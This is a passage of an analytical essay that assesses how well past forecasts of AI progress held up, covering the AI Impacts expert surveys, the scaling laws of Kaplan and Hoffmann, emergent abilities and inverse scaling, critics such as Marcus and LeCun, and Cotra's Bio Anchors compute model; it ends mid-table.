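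The three late tasks at the bottom of the table count as late whatever has happened since 2023, but the reasons may differ. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human *StarCraft* players but did not show that it could beat the very best, and the company then turned to other work. Large laboratories put even less effort into *Angry Birds*. Either game may have become feasible in the survey's sense without anyone proving it. That is less likely for laundry, because many companies want to sell a robot that folds it quickly.

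The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected household robots too soon and AI mathematics far too late, but their forecasts for many of the language tasks were close. A reader who used the survey to judge which jobs AI would affect first would have expected it to affect laundry work decades before mathematics.

Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of 2026, exactly ten years after the survey. Alexander judged that AI did six of these early. It has very probably done at least one more, reading a passage aloud in a voice that listeners take for human. Others are harder to grade without judges, such as playing an unfamiliar game as well as a human beginner after ten minutes, or assembling any Lego set. Respondents seem unlikely to have had fifteen separate reasons to settle on the same year, so they probably used "ten years" to mean that a task was fairly hard.

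### The 2022 round

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the new forecasts look much worse. By early 2023 AI had done nine of the tasks sooner than the new median forecast and none later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon.

The "none later" is less impressive than it sounds, because the earliest median in the 2022 list is 2024 and no task could have been late when Alexander graded the list in 2023. The medians for *Angry Birds* and *StarCraft* have since passed, and a grader who requires a demonstration may count both as late. The nine early successes are still a poor result for the forecasts, because so many should not have come within months if the stated probabilities were right.

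AI had already done some of these tasks by the time of the 2022 survey. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, and all three people who judged the milestones agreed that this met the poker task, yet the respondents' median forecast for it in 2022 was 2027. Alexander dates writing simple Python programs and grouping unfamiliar objects to 2021, but the respondents expected both in 2025.

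Perhaps the respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so imagined a harder version of the task. Alexander checked this by looking at five tasks that no AI could do at the time of the survey but that, according to the judges, ChatGPT could do when OpenAI released it three months later. The respondents' median forecasts for these tasks ranged from about four to ten years. These forecasts were just as far off, even though the respondents had no such reason to imagine harder versions. However, ChatGPT accounts for all five, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

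The respondents also did badly at predicting the order in which AI would do the tasks. The correlation between how soon they expected a task and whether AI had done it was only 0.1 to 0.2. The task they expected first, *Angry Birds*, was still undone when Alexander wrote. A general speedup or slowdown in progress would shift the dates without changing the order, so the respondents seem to have misjudged which tasks were hard for AI.

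To find out how the field went from good forecasts to bad ones in six years, Alexander compared the two medians for each task. If researchers had firm dates in mind and learned nothing new, the medians would have stayed the same. If they always placed a task the same distance away, as in Platt's law, the medians would have moved six years later. The median for the typical task moved three years later. The average shift was only about one year later because three tasks moved much earlier, research mathematics by 29 years, the Putnam by 24 and a best-selling novel by 14.

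Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty. They might say "six years" to express cautious confidence in 2016 and again in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the 2016 respondents look prescient and the 2022 respondents look foolish, although both reasoned the same way. The medians in the 2022 list fit this explanation quite well, since sixteen of the 32 fell in 2027, exactly five years ahead, and another six in 2032, exactly ten years ahead.

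It is reasonable for forecast dates to move somewhat later for tasks that AI had still not done, because if the chance of success is the same every year, the median forecast stays the same number of years away. But that can't justify moving the poker forecast from 2019 to 2027 after a machine had already won.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019, between these two rounds, for *Forecasting AI Progress*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 of human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every, or almost every, task that people now do. This definition is slightly looser than Grace's, but the date is almost the same as in her 2016 and 2022 rounds. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change wasn't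 statistically significant, so it doesn't show that researchers in general had pushed their dates back. Forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier over the same period.

Over the six years in which large language models arrived, the combined date for machines that could do everything stayed at about 2060, although the dates for individual tasks kept moving later. Platt's law doesn't describe the combined date well, because a fixed date gets closer every year.

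### Two wordings of one question

The surveys' most quoted result is also the one that depends most on wording. Grace's team asks some people when machines will be able to do every *task* (HLMI) and others when they will be able to do every *occupation* (the full automation of labour). It tells both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which each round's combined forecast put the chance of each milestone at 50%.

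| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Occupations consist mostly of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it, but they list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, despite an instruction not to.

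Probably few of the respondents had thought the question through. If both answers were sincere predictions, they would describe a very odd future. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, and some jobs to remain beyond it for another two generations. Alexander makes a similar point with a 2010 American poll, in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. The choice of synonym may sway people who form an opinion on the spot, though not people with firm views.

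Asking for the probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, also produces later dates. In the combined 2023 forecast, it doubled the wait for HLMI from 17 years to 34. Similarly, in 2016 respondents gave image classification a 50% chance by 2020 when asked for a year, and the same 50% chance by 2026 when asked for a probability. Together, these answers imply no chance of success between 2020 and 2026.

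The organisers reply that they found these effects themselves by asking similar questions in several ways. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team also had test respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how they understood each question. The team keeps every version in later rounds and reports the differences. It gives equal weight to the version that asks for years and the version that asks for probabilities, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

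That answers the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't make a date such as 2047 reliable. The median moves by 17 years when the question is reversed, and by about 70 when "task" becomes "occupation", so it is a poor guide to when anything will happen. The surveys are better at showing change, because every round has the same mixture of wordings. If respondents are biased in the same way each time, comparing one round with another cancels out the bias.

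### The jump in 2023

By that standard, the third round showed a real change. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI had moved by one year. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, it moved from 2060 to 2047. (Grace's team first reported the 2022 figure as 2059.) The date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Respondents who filled in probabilities gave later dates than the others, but even they now expected HLMI sooner than the combined forecast had a year earlier.

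Grace's team had added four venues, which might have brought in more optimistic people, but found no notable effect on opinion. The obvious cause of the shift is the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other chatbots between the surveys. The researchers deserve credit for responding. But the new models followed years of steady improvement, and the field apparently didn't change its long-range date until there was a product everyone could try.

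The nearer dates changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appear in all three rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. This is consistent with the 13-year shift in the distant date, since a task five years away can't move 13 years closer. Still, most of the movement was in the distant date, for which respondents had the least evidence. Nobody will be able to check those forecasts for decades, unless the event happens much earlier than predicted.

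Two forecasts about mathematics from the 2023 survey can already be checked. The combined forecast was 22 years until AI could prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years, or about 2050, until it could solve a long-standing unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The unsolved problem was the most distant of all 39 tasks, compared with 17 years for wiring a new house and 19 for researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper.

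### The 2024 round and the mathematics results of 2026

Grace ran the fourth round in December 2024, and the organisers published the results in 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But their forecast for when AI would solve a famous mathematics problem had not moved earlier, even though AI had improved a great deal since the 2023 survey. Todd gives their median as about 2054, roughly four years later than the 2023 figure. That difference is too small to mean much, particularly if the two figures come from different ways of combining the answers.

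AI solved such a problem 21 months later, in September 2026, when OpenAI's system settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The Clay Mathematics Institute's waiting period may decide many bets on these problems, but it doesn't affect the survey, whose question was about what a well-resourced laboratory could do.

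The 2024 forecast was about 28 years too late, a smaller error than the 40 years for theorem-proving in 2016, but it gave the actual outcome a lower probability. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies only about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, compared with 13% for the 2016 forecast. The 2024 respondents also had far more evidence. They had watched AI learn to write essays and programs, and some of them must have worked on the models that led to the proofs.

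Hardly anyone else forecast this well. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". He had expected AI to become good at difficult problems with known answers long before it had new ideas. He credits a few people with predicting the results, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who did so in July 2025.

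Experts also disagreed widely, which a single median hides. Sarma and colleagues report that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI a chance of about 81% or more of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it about 30% or less. Someone who had asked the first group would have been much less surprised in 2026 than someone who had read the survey's median. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. When Grace's team asked researchers in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

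The record in mathematics makes it more likely that the date for HLMI is also decades too late, because the researchers ranked research mathematics among the last tasks AI would master and AI has now done it. But they also forecast some tasks too early, such as laundry, which they expected by 2021. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and it won't happen by then if robots still can't work as well as a plumber or a cleaner.

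### The people who did not answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted replied. If the rest think differently, the results don't represent the field. Most criticism of the low response rate concerns the survey's questions about human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. The same objection applies to the forecast dates, because people excited by AI may also be keener to answer questions about its future.

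AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. A low response rate is still a weakness when other surveys share it, though. The organisers' stronger arguments concern who replied and why.

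The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid participants to give people without strong feelings a reason to answer. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average, 96% of those shown an ordinary question answered it. Many questions have only a few hundred answers because the organisers showed each one to a random fraction of the respondents, not because most respondents skipped questions, as critics sometimes thought.

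AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and in 2023 the Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate but made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower response rate can't have changed the result much.

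These checks can't detect a difference of opinion within each group. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered how large such a bias could be by supposing that people worried about AI were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. About 40% of respondents put the chance of extinction, or something equally bad, at 10% or more. If Christiano's factor of three were right, the true share would be about 18%, which is less than half the reported share but still a sizable minority. A factor of three also seems large for an invitation that didn't mention risk.

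If enthusiasts were more willing to reply, as seems likely, the researchers who didn't reply expected slower progress than those who did. The field as a whole would then have underestimated progress in mathematics and language by even more than the respondents did, so this bias can't explain why the forecast dates were too late.

A more basic objection is that AI researchers have no special ability to see the future, and Grace largely agrees. The respondents are experts in building AI, and many have rarely thought about the questions before. She treats the dates as rough estimates but defends asking for them. She argues that governments have to act on some guess about AI, and the combined guess of many informed people may be better than an unwritten one. The answers also show what researchers believe, which matters when someone claims that nobody in the field expects or worries about something.

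### What the same researchers thought about direction

In 2023, Grace's team also asked questions that didn't involve dates, including whether the area of AI respondents knew best had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Most said it had. The typical respondent had worked in the area for five years, so the second half was roughly 2021 to 2023. Although most respondents had noticed this acceleration, the combined forecast still put research mathematics more than twenty years away.

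The team also asked what had driven progress. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade if one contributing factor had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or the improvement in algorithms would have slowed it least. The differences were modest, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that the organisers suspect some misunderstood the question. As a group, the researchers leaned towards computing power as the main cause of progress but didn't think it was the only one.

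## 2018 to 2023: predictions that larger models would keep improving

Between 2018 and 2020, a few people forecast that neural networks would keep improving as developers trained larger ones with more computation. They were predicting what would drive progress as well as its direction. The researchers whom Grace's team surveyed in 2023 also credited computing power for AI's progress, but in hindsight.

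OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) measured how much computation well-known training runs used. The amount used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, roughly a tenfold increase each year. OpenAI wrote that more computation seemed to lead "predictably to better performance" within many existing fields. It was careful about the pace of growth, writing only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

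That caution was wise, because growth soon slowed. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, from late 2017, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) At the 3.4-month pace, the record would have grown about 500-fold by May 2020, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, not quite twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Growth then picked up again, and over the decade to 2022 the doubling time was closer to six months. Garfinkel had already pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's data could support the opposite forecast. If computation had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and such growth would be harder to sustain.

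Sutton (2019) argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that could use more computation eventually did better than programs built on researchers' own knowledge. He cited chess, Go, speech and vision, where researchers had repeatedly built in their knowledge and seen early gains. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep benefiting from more computation without limit. He gave no date, and by his account the same pattern took 20 years longer to appear in Go than in chess, so it would be hard to say when his claim had failed.

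Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues expressed the idea that larger models would keep improving as a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and concluded that "larger models will continue to perform better". Gwern made the most far-reaching prediction in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which followed GPT-3 later that year. According to the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have a design they can enlarge, they need only train ever larger networks, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally".

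This prediction was risky in 2020. Gwern had expected the gains from size to be fading by about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Five months after GPT-3's release, nobody else had published a comparable model even a tenth as large. Gwern took this as a sign that rival laboratories lacked conviction, and thought an arms race unlikely. That forecast was badly wrong, since three other models were larger than GPT-3 by early 2022. But the mistake does suggest that informed people doubted larger models would keep improving, so those who predicted it then deserve more credit than someone who predicts it today.

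### The power law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided the computation *C* well between the size of the model and the length of training, the loss followed a power law:

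*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)⁰·⁰⁵

Here *C*₀ is 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ is about 0.89. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 for ten, which raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token from 7.0% to 9.4%. Halving the loss takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much computation. The exponent has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds that nearly all studies that fit this simple form get about 0.05.

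The formula can't hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable and the loss can never reach zero. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that it would fail at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute. Their method increased the amount of training text only slowly as compute grew, and beyond that level the formula predicted a lower loss than the text could support. They conjectured that language models would reach their best possible performance around this point, but thought the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Google's PaLM used about 29,000 petaflop/s-days in 2022 and still improved on smaller models. This counts against the conjecture, but not decisively, because PaLM's compute was within that factor of ten.

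The recipe itself was wrong. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They blamed part of the difference on the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, so their figures for shorter training were worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a new formula:

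*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of computation can remove.

They then tested their forecast against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They predicted that a model a quarter of its size, trained with the same amount of computation on over four times as much text, would do better. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Their rule of thumb works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

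Kaplan and colleagues were therefore right that more computation lowers the loss, but wrong about how to divide it between model size and data. They had suggested that "Big models may be more important than big data", and laboratories followed that suggestion for two years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting this division improved models the size of GPT-2 as much as using 1.75 times the computation, and models the size of PaLM as much as using four times the computation. By the power law, four times the computation lowers the loss by about 7%, so the mistake wasted a lot of computation but was far too small to change the direction of the trend.

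### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results from the run. It based the prediction on a power law with a floor, *L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*, fitted to models that had used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

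OpenAI also predicted the share of GPT-4's attempts at short programming problems that would succeed, which is closer to a measure of skill. It left out the 15 hardest problems in the HumanEval test, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. This time it based them on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computation. The report shows the result for only one group, where the forecast was very accurate, and describes most of the other forecasts as almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

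OpenAI was forecasting its own product and published the forecasts only afterwards, so outsiders have to trust that it left out no failures. It also kept GPT-4's training computation secret, so nobody else can repeat the fit. Even so, a numerical forecast across a factor of 10,000 in computation could easily have been wrong. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) was more open, though it worked at a smaller scale. It predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average performance on a set of tasks to within 0.05%, using a twentieth of the computation needed to train that model. However, predicting performance on tasks took more computation than predicting loss, and the fit was often poor when models trained on English text were tested on code.

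The GPT-4 report contains a forecast of the model's loss on OpenAI's code, but none of its exam scores. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%. Nobody had predicted that change from the loss curve, though it mattered more to most people than the loss on OpenAI's code.

### When skills appear

Gwern had noticed this problem in 2020, when extending the curve to a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation gave a predicted loss of about 1.24, down from GPT-3's 1.73. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what new abilities that would bring, and knew of nobody else who did.

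Gwern also mixed up units in writing that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss actually fell by about a quarter. This correction makes the problem worse, because a fairly modest drop in loss produced a model that could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and the size of the drop did not indicate this ability.

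*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³ operations, so the threshold for the same skill depends on the model.

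Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, are evidence for the scaling forecast. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance with about eight times GPT-3's computation and no such redesign.

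Some of the apparent jumps come from scoring that makes steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection in 2023, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains it. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a completely correct answer rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

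Wei and colleagues had found something similar in six tasks, where the loss improved while accuracy was still flat. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, which don't have this problem, and they couldn't predict from the loss where a jump would come. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on some tasks starts to improve only after the loss falls below a threshold, even with smoother measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported cases.

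It doesn't matter much for forecasting who is right. If a skill improves smoothly even though its score jumps, someone can measure the smooth improvement in small models and extrapolate it, as OpenAI did for HumanEval. But this works only if the test already exists and the small models sometimes succeed, so it can't predict when models will gain a skill that nobody has thought to test.

A model's loss can also fall while its performance on a task gets worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). One winning task redefines π as 462, and larger models were more likely to keep using the usual value. Another, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but in the final question a good bet loses or a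 bad bet wins. Larger models were more likely to judge that bet by its result.

Forecasts that extended those downward trends would also have been wrong. GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, and *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that six of the 11 tasks turned upwards in sufficiently large models. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in a text, performance first improved with scale and then got worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models still do worse on between 3.9% and 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Some of those results are probably due to chance, since a search across many problems will always find a few where larger models happen to do worse. These findings refute the idea that a larger model is better at everything, but they don't contradict the power law, which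 is about average loss.

### The sceptics

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of neural networks, including that they needed huge numbers of examples, transferred poorly to unfamiliar situations, struggled with open-ended inference, and were opaque and hard to trust. He argued that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques, especially ones that handle symbols and rules explicitly, to reach human-level AI, but he didn't predict that progress would stop.

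Two of these complaints are weaker now. GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a handful of examples, and it is hard to argue that systems that have settled famous mathematical problems can't do open-ended inference. The complaint about opacity still stands, because researchers can't yet tell which changes in a model's behaviour reflect changes in its internal workings. Marcus's main conclusion is still unresolved, because he never specified how much help from other methods would prove him right. He could point out that mathematicians often use ordinary symbolic software to check the proofs that AI produces, but neural networks help to find those proofs.

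Marcus's bolder 2022 essay in *Nautilus*, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, that predicting words is different from understanding them, and that larger models were not becoming reliably truthful. The first two points are reasonable, and Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a lower loss might not mean better performance on useful tasks. But "hitting a wall" suggests that progress is about to stop, and a year later GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI admitted that GPT-4 still invented facts, so Marcus was right about reliability. He has since made a mistake that is easier to check, when, as Todd reports, he called Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy".

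The blogger nostalgebraist made a more precise directional forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), predicting that people would make "wonderful new things" with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 wasn't. Nostalgebraist expected them to get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but wrote that "little will come of it".

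This forecast was partly right for GPT-4. Although GPT-4 did very well on the bar exam, it scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a multiple-choice mathematics contest for school pupils. That is the average score from random guessing. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, was in the bottom 5%. By 2026 the forecast looked badly wrong, because mathematics and programming had become two of AI's greatest strengths. However, the models responsible for this improvement were not simply larger versions of GPT-4.

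Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that text contains too little information about the physical world. In a 2022 interview, he doubted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. The following year, GPT-4 could answer questions about such situations. His broader point has held up better, since robots still can't do much ordinary housework.

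LeCun also argued that a system that writes one token at a time will drift into error. If each token has a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, an answer of 1,000 tokens will be right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the system can't correct its mistakes. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, which usually makes them more accurate. However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents specially designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

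The last of these warnings came in November 2024, when The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that leading laboratories were getting less than they had hoped from larger training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. He later argued that the supply of text was limited because there is only one internet.

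The forecast included diminishing returns from the beginning, since each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the last. The reports were still right that pretraining alone had become an inefficient way to improve models. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. By the company's own figures, it solved 37% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 9% for its predecessor GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a much smaller model. Readers who took the reports to mean that AI was slowing down were wrong. Astral Codex Ten notes a break in the trend of METR's time horizon in 2024, after which the time horizon grew faster.

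### Confirmation or replacement

The o3-mini model was a *reasoning model*, which is a pretrained language model that developers train further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It then uses more computation on each question because it works through intermediate steps. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

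This fits Sutton's forecast very well, because reinforcement learning is a form of learning and trying out many steps is a form of search. Both improve with more computation and don't require programmers to write down how a mathematician thinks. It isn't evidence for or against the forecast by Kaplan and colleagues, because their formula covers only the loss in predicting text.

The strong scaling hypothesis is harder to judge. If it means that enlarging a text predictor is enough, the contest results count against it, because GPT-4.5 gained much less from its size than o3-mini did from its extra training. But Gwern's essay was broader. It described a network 100 times larger, trained on text, images and video, as the core of a system that learned and planned by reinforcement learning across thousands of tasks. A note added to the essay in October 2025 calls this picture "Roughly" correct.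 That seems fair, but a hypothesis that covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking is much harder to refute than one about pretraining alone.

Gwern listed reasons to doubt the hypothesis, which are in effect results that would have refuted it. The table compares four of them with what has happened since.

| Possible result, as of 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The loss stops improving long before models become useful | Has not happened |
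| Models absorb more facts but never learn to reason | Partly true of GPT-4, false of reasoning models |
| Training needs more text than exists | A real constraint by 2024, which other kinds of training have eased |
| Abstract thought needs an entirely different kind of network | No sign of it so far |

Todd forecast in 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the models would all keep working, and that forecast has also held so far. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scaling laws "have mostly held" and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning.

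It is harder to show that computation was the main cause of the improvement. Astral Codex Ten cites estimates that training computation has grown about 3.6-fold a year and that better algorithms have contributed almost as much. This fits Sutton's view that the algorithms worth finding are those that make use of computation. But the estimates also fit the view that clever ideas drove the improvement, and Costa's seven systems are too few to separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would be to train a model with GPT-4's methods and a thousand times its computation, without adding reinforcement learning for reasoning. No laboratory has published such a test, and running one would make little commercial sense.

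## 2020 to 2026: compute models and scenarios that gave dates

If more computation reliably improves AI, forecasters can calculate when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it needs and how fast the supply is growing. Moravec tried this in 1988 using the speed of the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead used the computation needed for training. Her report, Bio Anchors, became the best-known dated forecast of the early 2020s, and several later forecasters used her framework with different numbers.

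### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that number, and how many operations a developer could buy each year. Her forecast date is the first year in which a developer could buy enough operations to train the model.

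Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) made six guesses from biology and gave each a weight. The table shows her weights and the median for each guess, with the medians taken from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
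| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but with hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but with weeks to years at a time | 10³⁷ | 15% |
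| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm. She estimated that all the ancestors alive at any one time together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second, or about 10⁴¹ operations over a billion years.

The three "horizon" anchors estimate training computation by multiplying three quantities. The first is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, about 10¹⁶, which is ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. The second is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network's parameters helped. The third is the number of such trials, which grows almost in proportion to the network's size. With a horizon of 10⁵ seconds (a little over a day) and 10¹³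 trials, training takes 10³⁴ operations. A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much computation, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra then lowered the probability of low compute requirements. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar with about 10²³ operations for roughly $1 million. If that much compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ operations and gave less weight to amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

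To project the supply of computation, she assumed that its price would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that the computation needed for training would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved.

Together these assumptions gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052 or 2053, depending on the account, and Cotra rounded it to 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that she moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022.

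### The growth rate was wrong

*Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of Bio Anchors cites John Crox's comparison of Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year.

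A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* per year takes *n*/log₁₀(*g*) years to grow by *n* orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took somewhat more than 10²³ operations to train, and the middle of Cotra's range was around 10³⁵, so the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it takes to close that gap at different growth rates.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cross the gap |
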